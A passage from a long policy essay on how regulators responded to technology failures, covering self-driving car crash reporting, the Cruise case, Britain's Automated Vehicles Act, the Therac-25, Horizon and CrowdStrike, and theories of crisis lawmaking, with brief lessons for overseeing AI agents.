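| Property damage only | By the 15th of the next month, with some exceptions | No report |

A company must report a crash with damage of $1,000 or less only if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved, which leaves out many cases where another driver bumped into a stationary robotaxi. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. An airline that fails to report an accident faces a maximum penalty of $1,000.

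The 2025 amendments loosened the order, which had required companies to report a serious crash within one day and update the report after ten. The amendments also added the $1,000 threshold, stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only result was a tow, and ended the monthly reports required even when nothing had happened.

The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026 NHTSA considered requests to change it but left it unchanged, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. In the meantime, it has had to ask the White House budget office to reinstate its approval to collect the reports, a three-year approval that dated from March 2023. Nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number.

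### What crash counts leave out

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so crash counts alone don't show whose cars crash more often per mile. Suppose one company's cars crash 40 times in 20 million miles and another's crash 10 times in 1 million miles. The second company would report fewer crashes, but its crash rate would be five times as high, at 10 per million miles compared with 2. Even crashes per mile can mislead if one fleet works in crowded city centres and the other on quiet suburban roads.

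The totals also depend on what a company knows. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to tell it about them. Consumer Reports (2026) gives the example of Ford, which learned of one fatal crash involving its Level 2 system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when NTSB investigators called a month after it happened. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up that collection to report crashes.

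Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that can monitor its cars to have a duty to find and report crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source. That doesn't answer the objection, because a company that doesn't look for crashes still has nothing to report, just as a company that doesn't look for data breaches has none to report.

The order also doesn't cover near misses. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has faced scrutiny because its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, but the order doesn't require a report when a car passes a stopped school bus without crashing. NHTSA declined to add near misses because reporting them would create extra work for companies.

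The reports can point to a fault worth investigating. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a self-driving car developer, after identifying 16 crashes in Texas. Some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles. By August Avride had recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride said its incidents had become steadily less frequent per mile driven, but the order doesn't require companies to report the mileage that outsiders would need to check this.

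### Cruise and the incomplete report

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

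Cruise staff met officials the next day and played them a video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they were relying on the video to show it. Internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned.

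Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and in return prosecutors deferred the case. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a month later.

Cruise made all three payments, about $2.1 million in total, because of what it told officials or left out, not because of how the car drove. The first impact would have been difficult for any driver to avoid, and Cruise could correct the pull-over fault with a software update. Uber, whose car killed someone, gave the NTSB extensive data and was not charged. So the American system has been better at punishing misleading accounts of a crash than at deciding who was responsible for the driving.

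The suspension probably hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. A company that needs a permit has a strong reason to be frank with the regulator that issues it, if the regulator is likely to find out the truth. In this case, NHTSA had the full video, and the state learned of the dragging from another agency.

### Britain's new legal roles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for a crash. In March 2018, shortly before the Tempe crash, the government asked the law commissions, its official advisers on law reform, to review the subject. They reported in January 2022 and recommended offences for withholding safety information, almost two years before Cruise withheld such information. The Act therefore came mainly from planned reform, though both crashes gave its supporters good examples.

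Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to step in. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act then creates three roles:

- The authorised self-driving entity is the company that answers for how the vehicle drives itself. It is usually the manufacturer or the software developer.
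- The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't driving.
- The licensed operator oversees journeys with no user-in-charge, such as those of a driverless taxi.

Companies must give regulators safety information. Withholding it or giving false information is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to 14 years if the information concerned a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. Statutory inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong but, like air accident investigators, they do not assign blame.

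### One crash under the Act

Suppose a car has government authorisation to drive itself on motorways. Its owner, Helen, is in the driver's seat reading her email. The car fails to recognise a broken-down van and hits it, seriously injuring the van's driver.

Helen is the user-in-charge, so she is not guilty of careless or dangerous driving. The van driver claims from Helen's insurer, which an earlier Act of 2018 requires to pay without proof that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The regulator can fine the authorised self-driving entity, order it to fix the software, or suspend its authorisation.

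Suppose the car had asked Helen to take over within ten seconds, then hit the van four seconds after that time ran out. She lost her immunity when the ten seconds ended, so the police could treat her as a careless driver. The company may still be held responsible, because an authorised car has to cope safely with someone who doesn't respond, for example by stopping. If Helen was drunk, she committed an offence even while the software was driving, since her immunity covers only the way the car drives.

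If the car was a taxi carrying only passengers, they are not responsible for it. The self-driving entity is still responsible for the driving, and the licensed operator has to notice the crash and respond. If the self-driving entity knew from its tests that the software missed stationary vans and hid this to get authorisation, it faces the more serious offence, and individual managers can also be prosecuted.

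The Act would not have helped Vasquez. Her job was to watch the road and step in, so her car would not have counted as driving itself, and she would still have been legally the driver. The new roles do not cover test cars with safety drivers, where the software is least proven.

None of this has been tested in court. The government planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. During 2026, officials were still working out the detailed regulations and safety principles.

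### Recalls in place of roles

The United States has no national equivalent of these roles. NHTSA regulates vehicles and can have unsafe ones recalled, while the states regulate drivers, so who legally counts as the driver varies by state. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

Software recalls work quickly because one update can correct a whole fleet. Waymo recently recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). But a recall comes after the fault has appeared on the road, and no federal rule yet sets how well the software must drive.

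The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is now working on requirements for self-driving cars. An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules describes "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests of driving behaviour. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Bloomberg that he wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA is also removing rules written for human drivers, and has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars designed never to have a human driver.

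The American approach let companies put thousands of robotaxis on the road while Britain was still writing regulations, and it has produced far more evidence about how these cars fail. Its weakness is that responsibility is settled after each crash, by whichever prosecutor or agency takes up the case. Under the five tests, the crash-reporting order extends NHTSA's existing oversight of vehicle defects, while the British Act would create a distinct governance category once in force.

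### Safety drivers and AI agents

Companies often have a person approve an AI agent's riskier actions, which puts that person in much the same position as Vasquez. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests is likely to approve the next one after only a glance. If that request deletes a customer's records, the log will show a named employee's approval. Before relying on human approval, a company should find out whether the approver has enough time and information to spot a bad request. It could insert some requests that should be refused and count how many are approved. Uber could have done something similar by watching its own recordings.

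The British rule on handovers is also useful for AI agents. An agent that needs help could tell a person what it needs and how long they have to reply, and pause or take another safe action if no reply comes. Pausing is often easier for software than for a car on a motorway.

The comparison with AI agents is weaker in other respects. Britain's authorisation of self-driving cars depends on a benchmark that courts have applied for decades, the careful and competent driver. No such benchmark exists for an agent that can both book travel and edit a database. A car is also a single product with one company that can answer for it, which is often not true of an agent.

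Counts of agent incidents will have the same gap as the American crash data unless a reporting rule also requires data on how many tasks the agents carried out and what access they had.

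## Failures that produced no new category, or only a late one

New rules followed most of the failures described so far, but those cases are well known partly because they changed something. Three computer failures that changed less are a useful check on this pattern. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The British Post Office used data from faulty accounting software as evidence against hundreds of innocent people. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

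### How the Therac-25 overdosed patients

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a far more intense electron beam at a target. A turntable moved different equipment into the beam's path for each type of treatment, and if the turntable was in the wrong position, the raw beam could hit the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware to prevent this. Leveson and Turner found in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that the state-owned manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

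One of the software faults came from a counter. While an operator set up a treatment, the program ran the same test hundreds of times, each time adding one to a number stored in a single byte. The program checked the turntable only if the number was not zero. A byte holds only values from 0 to 255, so on every 256th run the number returned to zero and the program skipped the check. In January 1987 an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed "set" at that moment, and the machine fired with the turntable in the wrong position.

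A different fault, in how the software handled changes to a prescription, caused two overdoses in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20 had the same fault, but its hardware prevented injuries.

The first overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The hospital's physicist later estimated that the patient had received at least one dose of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal dose is about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could have done this, and its engineers said no. AECL later told the clinics in Yakima and Tyler that an overdose was impossible and that it knew of no other incidents. It had estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, in a safety analysis that left out programming errors.

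In April 1986, more than ten months after the first overdose, AECL filed an accident report with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA declared the machine defective within three weeks. After the 1987 accident, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and they allowed it back only with new hardware protection.

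The FDA could act quickly once it knew of a problem, but the law gave it few ways to find out. According to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting*, manufacturers had been required to report deaths and injuries since 1984, but hospitals, which saw the patients, had not. An earlier GAO study, which Leveson and Turner cite, found that the FDA heard about less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

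### Eleven years to an enforceable design rule

Several changes to device regulation came after the overdoses, but their links to the Therac-25 are uneven.

| Date | Change | Link to the Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | FDA publishes task force reports on software in medical devices | None, since it came first |
| September 1987 | FDA drafts a policy on computer products | Plausible, eight months after the last overdose |
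| November 1990 | Congress passes the Safe Medical Devices Act | Partial |
| November 1991 | Hospitals must start reporting | Close match to what went wrong |
| October 1996 | FDA requires manufacturers to control how they design devices | Weak |
| June 1998 | FDA starts enforcing the design rules | Weak |
| 2006 | First edition of IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software | Weak |

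The U.S. Congress imposed the reporting duty on hospitals in the *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990*. Cooper (1991) warned in *New Law Requires Hospitals to Report Device-Related Injuries and Deaths* that hospitals had to start reporting on 28 November 1991, whether or not the FDA had finished writing the regulations. If this duty had existed in 1985, the FDA might have heard about the Marietta overdose before the later ones, but only if the hospital had accepted that the machine was to blame.

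Congress had other reasons to act. It had separately investigated artificial heart valves made by Shiley, a Californian company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Irvine Firm, FDA Assailed Over Faulty Heart Valves*.

The Act also gave the FDA power over how manufacturers design their products. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) traces this power to a study of recalls between 1983 and 1989. About 44 per cent of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls were design faults that better factory work couldn't have fixed. A later study put the share above 90 per cent for software failures. The Therac-25 recalls fall within the first study's period, but they would have been only a few of the many cases it covered.

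The clearest congressional response to the overdoses was a House committee's study of software, which began in 1986 after a radiation machine, evidently the Therac-25, harmed patients. The Christian Science Monitor's *House Study Exposes Bad Software* reports that the committee found the FDA lacked adequate means to test software, but the study was mainly about how the government buys software. William Wulf of the National Science Foundation agreed with the findings but doubted they would matter, since there had been "lots of reports, but little done about it".

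The FDA expected the 1996 rule to prevent at least 36 deaths a year. Its consultants estimated that design faults had contributed to 49 deaths in 1991. A panel of engineers and regulatory specialists then reviewed 100 recalls and judged that proper design controls would have prevented about 73 per cent of them. Applying that share to the 49 deaths gives 36. The agency estimated that the rule would cost industry no more than about $82 million a year. These figures are a forecast based on a panel's opinion, so they are poor evidence of what the rule achieved.

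In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) praises the FDA's first response but calls its follow-through weak. Similar overdoses continued, and she thinks the agency puts more effort into collecting accident reports than into preventing accidents. She also warns that standards which name particular techniques go out of date almost at once and can take a decade to revise.

Medical devices were already a distinct governance category when the Therac-25 went on sale, so the changes extended that category. The design rule became enforceable eleven years after the last overdose. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), in force since February 2026, changed the rule again to match the international quality standard for devices.

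### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many of those branches, had to make up shortfalls that Horizon showed, many of which did not exist. Sub-postmasters were also prosecuted, mostly by the Post Office itself, and some went to prison for theft or false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900.

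The law on computer evidence changed just as Horizon arrived. Under a 1984 Act, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended abolishing this test, and since 2000 English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

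Suppose Horizon shows that a branch is £9,000 short. The prosecution produces the printout, and the court presumes that the software was working. If the sub-postmaster can show that it may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it wasn't. Denying that she took the money doesn't show that. Fujitsu and the Post Office hold the error records, and she doesn't know which ones to ask for. An expert may cost more than the missing money.

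Computer records appear in a huge number of cases, and Thimbleby notes in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption speeds up litigation by avoiding technical arguments about each system.

The 1984 test might not have protected the sub-postmasters either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, so a prosecutor could pass the test without calling an expert. The Post Office could have called someone from Fujitsu, as it did in some trials anyway.

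### Why it took twenty years

Horizon's victims appeared one at a time in different courts, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having problems. Each guilty plea or conviction seemed to confirm that the software was right, which made the next sub-postmaster easier to convict. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists other obstacles, including incomplete disclosure, cost, and judges and lawyers who lacked the technical knowledge to question a computer.

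A trade magazine published several sub-postmasters' stories in 2009. The High Court did not find that Horizon had serious faults until December 2019, after more than 500 sub-postmasters had sued together. Combining their cases allowed them to pay for experts and obtain Fujitsu's records of known errors. Most convictions still stood in January 2024, when a television drama made the scandal a national issue. That May, Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

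The 2024 Act did not change the presumption. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had proposed changing it in November 2020, at the Ministry of Justice's request, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). Their proposal would have required the party relying on a computer to disclose records such as known faults and audits of the system. Two members of the group were still arguing for reform in 2025, Mason in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* and Thimbleby in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*.

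The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025 on the presumption that computers work correctly. In September 2026 its website still showed no response, and there is no sign that the presumption had changed by the end of that year. The ministry has warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could delay cases, including rape cases that rely on digital evidence. It therefore suggested that any change cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and exclude what a device records, such as text messages and photographs.

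That line would be hard to draw for AI agents. A log of the commands an agent ran looks like something a device recorded, while the agent's own summary of its work is clearly generated. A company might offer either as proof of what an employee told the agent to do. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, calls for moving the burden of proof to the party relying on the software, because even experts may struggle to explain what some algorithms did.

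Other parts of the response are unfinished too. Reviews of about 100 prosecutions by the benefits department were moving slowly in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). In October the compensation advisory board was worried that legal regulators lacked the powers to investigate the lawyers involved, according to Rose's *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (2026).

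### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike failure was obvious the same day. CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for signs of an attack and runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file of new threat information that the software couldn't read correctly. CrowdStrike's own review found that the software supplied 20 pieces of data where the new file required 21. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had crashed could not download the correction. Staff often had to repair them one by one, and Microsoft released a USB recovery tool, as TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes.

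The 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). The disruption was out of proportion to that share because so many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

A House subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive that September, and he apologised. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million, sued the company in October. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited what it owed and that Delta's own systems had slowed the recovery. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue several claims, including gross negligence. The federal Department of Transportation opened an investigation into how Delta had treated its passengers, not into CrowdStrike.

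The suppliers changed their practices without a new law. CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of file in stages, so that a faulty one should crash a few machines before it reaches the rest. It also gave customers more control over when they receive the files. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) said this was "not a Microsoft incident", but the company later began work to let security products run outside the most sensitive part of Windows.

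The outage does not seem to have led to any American duty to test or stage software updates. The European Union adopted its Cyber Resilience Act three months after the outage, but the Commission had proposed it in 2022. Most of its duties start in December 2027, and they mainly concern security weaknesses that attackers could exploit. American rules on reporting cyber incidents also focus on unauthorised activity, so they are poorly suited to cases where a supplier breaks its customers' computers by mistake.

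### What was missing

| | Therac-25 | Horizon | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated victims | No, six patients at four clinics | Not until they sued together | A few, such as Delta |
| Visible event | No | No | Yes |
| Agreed cause | After about a year | After about twenty years | Within days |
| Willing regulator | Yes, once it knew | None for computer evidence | None for software updates |
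| Ready proposal | Partly | Yes, from 2020 | Staged releases, but no prominent bill |

The CrowdStrike outage was a visible event with an agreed cause, which the other two cases lacked, yet it produced the least law. Horizon eventually had everything except an official responsible for computer evidence. The Ministry of Justice could change the presumption that computers work correctly, but it also has to keep the courts moving, and the presumption helps with that. The FDA was the only regulator with clear responsibility for the product that failed, and the Therac-25 is the only case that led to lasting general rules that fit the failure. Three hand-picked cases can't establish that having a responsible regulator made the difference, especially since problems with heart valves were pushing Congress in the same direction.

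### Was existing law enough?

These failures may have produced little new law because little was needed. This argument works best for CrowdStrike, which lost money and reputation, corrected its release process within weeks, and faces a customer with the legal resources to challenge it. A rule requiring slow, staged releases could also do harm, because a security update that arrives a day late may leave a hospital open to an attack that is already spreading. The argument is weaker for people who had no contract with CrowdStrike, such as stranded passengers and patients with cancelled appointments, because they can't negotiate its terms or switch to a competitor.

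Existing law was adequate for stopping the Therac-25 but not for discovering that it was dangerous. A separate category for medical software would have added little in 1985. Requiring hospitals to report problems would have been more useful, and Congress needed only to extend existing law to do that.

English prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that undermined their case, and the Post Office failed in that duty. Defenders of existing law can point out that a prosecutor could also hide known faults under a stricter rule. But a defendant can't complain about a missing document she has never heard of. If every prosecution based on accounting software had to include the system's list of known errors, the defence and the judge would notice a missing list on the first day.

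## Why some failures change the rules and others do not

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law ten weeks after the *Moselle* exploded in 1838. English courts still presume that a computer works properly, seven years after a judge found serious faults in Horizon. Political scientists explain such differences mainly by what makes legislators notice a problem and which proposals are available when they do.

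### Focusing events

The American political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden disasters that make the public and officials pay more attention to a problem. By his definition, they are also rare, harm mainly one place or group, and become known to everyone at about the same time. The theory predicts that one explosion that kills 150 people will change what legislators discuss more than 150 separate accidents will.

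Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His model, as set out in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, explains attention to a disaster by its media coverage, its deaths and damage, its scope, how many people speak up about it and what they think of existing policy. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes.

Congressional testimony suggests why. Witnesses discussing a particular earthquake talked mostly about disaster relief, but those discussing earthquakes in general talked mostly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. Hurricane witnesses talked mainly about relief in both situations. Earthquakes, unlike hurricanes, seem to have had a group of people promoting a policy between disasters.

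Industrial accidents, unlike natural disasters, involve a company that wants attention to move elsewhere. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events, natural or industrial, changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. They could also bring in interest groups, which often tried to widen or contain the issue.

This evidence is about what people discuss, and discussion does not always lead to a new law. The CrowdStrike outage was clearly a focusing event, yet it produced almost no law. The theory also has trouble explaining responses to harm that builds up slowly. In 1966, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, credits that toll with helping to shift regulation from preventing collisions towards protecting the people inside cars, a change that no single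 crash caused.

### Policy windows

John Kingdon, another political scientist, paid more attention to the proposals. In his theory, as the law professor Roberta Romano summarises it in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, a disaster or a change in the national mood opens a window, a period when the public is receptive to government action. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people with a favourite policy, then present that policy as the solution. They usually had the policy before the disaster.

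Kingdon's theory therefore predicts that the text of a new rule will often be older than the failure credited for it. It also predicts that a failure will change little if nobody has a proposal ready before attention moves on.

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, compares government responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. It includes a chapter by Birkland and Megan Warnement on focusing events and regulation. The book treats stricter rules as one of several possible responses. A government can also reorganise an agency, require more disclosure or act mostly for show. On this view, the size of a disaster is a poor guide to the response, and comparisons have to consider what kind of change each government made.

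### The quarrel over laws made in a crisis

Romano accepts Kingdon's account and thinks it describes a bad way to make law. After a financial crisis, legislators who want to be re-elected have to act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they turn to proposals designed for a different problem. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes a group of scholars who share this view and call the results "bubble laws".

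The main example in *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires listed companies to have independent audit committees. Romano counted four studies of whether companies perform better with such committees, and none found that they did. This is limited evidence against the requirement, because Congress wanted honest accounts rather than higher profits. But Romano also argues that research gave little support to the idea that these reforms reduce audit failures.

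A mistaken law is hard to undo because both chambers of Congress and the President have to agree. Romano points out that Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from section 404(b), which requires an auditor's report on internal controls. Leaving the hard questions to agencies doesn't help much. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, called for 400 sets of rules and 87 studies, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines within a year.

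Her remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law passed in a crisis expires after five or six years unless Congress renews it. By then, people should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law costs.

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the Columbia law professor John Coffee relies on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Banks can therefore usually defeat investors. A crisis changes this for a while, because an ambitious politician will organise the investors.

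Once a crisis fades, the industry regains its influence. Agencies write weak rules, enforcement slackens and legislators repeal parts of the law. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traces it back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. The American securities laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century before they were seriously loosened, but parts of Dodd-Frank lasted only a few years. When Coffee wrote, regulators had drafted the act's rules on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them. Congress had also raised the asset threshold for the closest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion.

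Coffee concedes that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low and that section 404(b) cost small companies too much, but he thinks the second half of the cycle removes such mistakes fast enough. He says that officials "quickly" cut back 404(b), while Romano cites the same change as an example of delay.

He has two objections to sunset clauses. Financial firms would dominate the review, and Romano, who faults Congress for legislating without evidence, has little evidence for her own remedy. She replies that 35 state legislatures passed sunset laws for their agencies in the late 1970s and that studies of those laws were broadly favourable. The sunset reviews abolished some agencies, though no major ones, and improved others. She admits that the research is limited and mostly qualitative.

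### Does Congress legislate more after a crisis?

*Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) tests part of Romano's argument using 25 important federal banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. It counts a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three banking crises or within two years afterwards. Ten laws met this definition.

By her dates, the crisis periods cover 21 of those 84 years. Congress passed 10 important banking laws in the crisis years, or 0.48 a year, and 15 in the other 63 years, or 0.24 a year, so the rate was twice as high in crisis periods. In her regression, the odds that a given year produced at least one such law were nearly four times as high in a crisis period (e^1.35 ≈ 3.9).

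She also reports that the ten crisis laws cluster in time more than chance would explain. The regression is better evidence, because her method nearly guarantees this clustering. A law could count as crisis-driven only if it fell within one of three short periods.

Laws from crisis periods also contained more regulation and led to more of it, although one of the three crises had much less effect than the others. The method can't distinguish laws caused by a crisis from laws that would have passed anyway, and Romano describes the result as an association. She also says that more regulation isn't necessarily bad policy, a milder view than in her earlier writing.

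### Sixteen failures compared

The delays below run from the date in the second column to the date the duty was adopted, even if it took effect later. The two accounting standards of 1939 and 1974 created professional rather than legal duties.

| Failure | Date | First binding duty | Delay in years | What existed beforehand | Five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle* | April 1838 | Steamboat Act, July 1838 | 0.2 | A bill the Senate had passed | All five |
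| Grover factory | March 1905 | Massachusetts boiler rules, from 1907 | About 2 | No known draft | At least four, records unclear |
| McKesson & Robbins | December 1938 | Checks on stock and debtors, May 1939 | 0.4 | Optional practice | No legal duty-holder or records duty |
| Equity Funding | Early 1973 | Computer processing standard, 1974 | Under 2 | A book and a committee | No legal duty-holder or records duty |
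| Therac-25 | June 1985 | Hospital reporting, November 1990 | 5.4 | Reporting by manufacturers | Extension |
| Barings | February 1995 | Singapore futures law, April 1995; Basel II text, 2004 | 0.1; about 9 | Review of the 1988 accord | Extension; all five once adopted nationally |
| Enron | December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 0.7 | Controls reports at large banks | All five |
| California payroll breach | April 2002 | Notification law, September 2002 | 0.4 | A bill, perhaps without the duty | Definition, duty-holder, consequence |
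| ChoicePoint | February 2005 | Laws in other states, from 2005 | Under 1 | California's law | Varies by state |
| Flash Crash | May 2010 | Single-stock halts, June 2010 | 0.1 | Market-wide halts | Extension |
| Knight Capital | August 2012 | Market access rule, November 2010 | −1.7 | The rule itself | All five, as an extension |
| Tempe crash | March 2018 | US crash reports, June 2021; British Act, 2024 | 3.3; about 6 | Voluntary assessments; a planned review | Extension; all five once in force |
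| Horizon judgment | December 2019 | None by December 2026 | 7 so far | Older rule, abolished | None |
| SolarWinds | December 2020 | Incident reporting Act, March 2022 | 1.3 | State and European laws | Depends on the final rule |
| Colonial Pipeline | May 2021 | Pipeline reporting order, within weeks | Under 0.1 | Existing powers | Extension |
| CrowdStrike | July 2024 | None in the US by December 2026 | 2.4 so far | No prominent bill | None |

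Several of the starting dates are debatable, and changing them changes the measured delay. Counting from the last disaster in a series makes reform look quicker. The steamboat delay is ten weeks by that count, but 8.4 years if it starts with the *Helen McGregor* explosion of February 1830, which prompted the inquiry. The Therac-25 delay falls from 5.4 years to 3.8 if the count starts at the last overdose. Horizon was already producing false shortfalls around 1999, and counting from then would make its delay about 27 years. The end date also matters, because the reporting duty in the SolarWinds Act still did not apply to anyone by November 2026.

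Even so, the delays fit Kingdon's theory fairly well. After the *Moselle*, Enron and ChoicePoint failures, lawmakers had a bill or an existing law to copy, and new duties followed within a year. After the Grover explosion, the Therac-25 overdoses and the Tempe crash, there was no known draft of the eventual duty, and the new duties took between two and five and a half years to arrive. But a draft isn't enough by itself. Lawyers and computer scientists gave the Ministry of Justice a proposal on computer evidence in November 2020, and the ministry hasn't adopted it.

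Speed also says little about quality, as the weak Act of 1838 illustrates.

### Old proposals and later dilution

Romano is right that these laws recycle older proposals, but the cases only partly support her claim that older proposals fit new problems badly. Section 404 extended a rule that large banks had followed since 1991 to most listed companies, and it addressed a real weakness at WorldCom. The SEC proposed the market access rule before the Flash Crash and adopted it six months afterwards. The rule had little to do with what went wrong that day, but it was much more relevant to Knight's later failure.

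Congress took 14 years to replace the weak inspections of 1838, which supports her point about how hard laws are to change. A sunset clause might have forced a review in 1844. Explosions per mile travelled had roughly halved by then, largely because boats had better equipment, but Congress could easily have credited the Act and renewed it.

A six-year sunset clause in Sarbanes-Oxley would have had a similar problem. It would have expired in July 2008, when auditors had used the cheaper 2007 standard for only about a year. The SEC had not yet published its cost survey, and the study that estimated the harm from exempting small companies did not come out until 2017. A six-year clause in the SolarWinds Act would expire in March 2028, perhaps a little over a year after companies start filing reports. If legislators want a sunset clause, the period should probably start when the duty takes effect,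 and someone should collect evidence from that day.

One rule in the table, the American order on reporting self-driving car crashes, already has an expiry date, and regulators have amended it three times. In 2025 they stopped requiring monthly reports when there was nothing to report, which seems useful. They also stopped requiring reports of some Level 2 crashes, which loses information. Coffee and Romano would probably describe that year's changes quite differently, and both would be partly right.

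Coffee's claim about organised opposition fits the *Moselle* and WorldCom, since each disaster helped a stalled or disputed bill pass. But new rules do not always require a crisis. Britain's self-driving car law came mainly from a planned review, and Romano notes that no crisis in member countries' banks prompted Basel II.

Rules that follow financial failures are often weakened or dropped. Congress and the SEC have repeatedly narrowed section 404(b), and the CFTC dropped its detailed rules for automated trading before they took effect. But Congress made the steamboat laws stricter in 1852 and 1871, and California has repeatedly added to its data protection duties since 2002. Breach notification laws may keep their supporters interested in a way that capital requirements can't, because every breach letter reminds a customer that the problem exists.

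Large companies don't always want rules repealed. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, describing burdensome regulation as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business. A firm that has already paid to comply may prefer that new competitors have to pay too.

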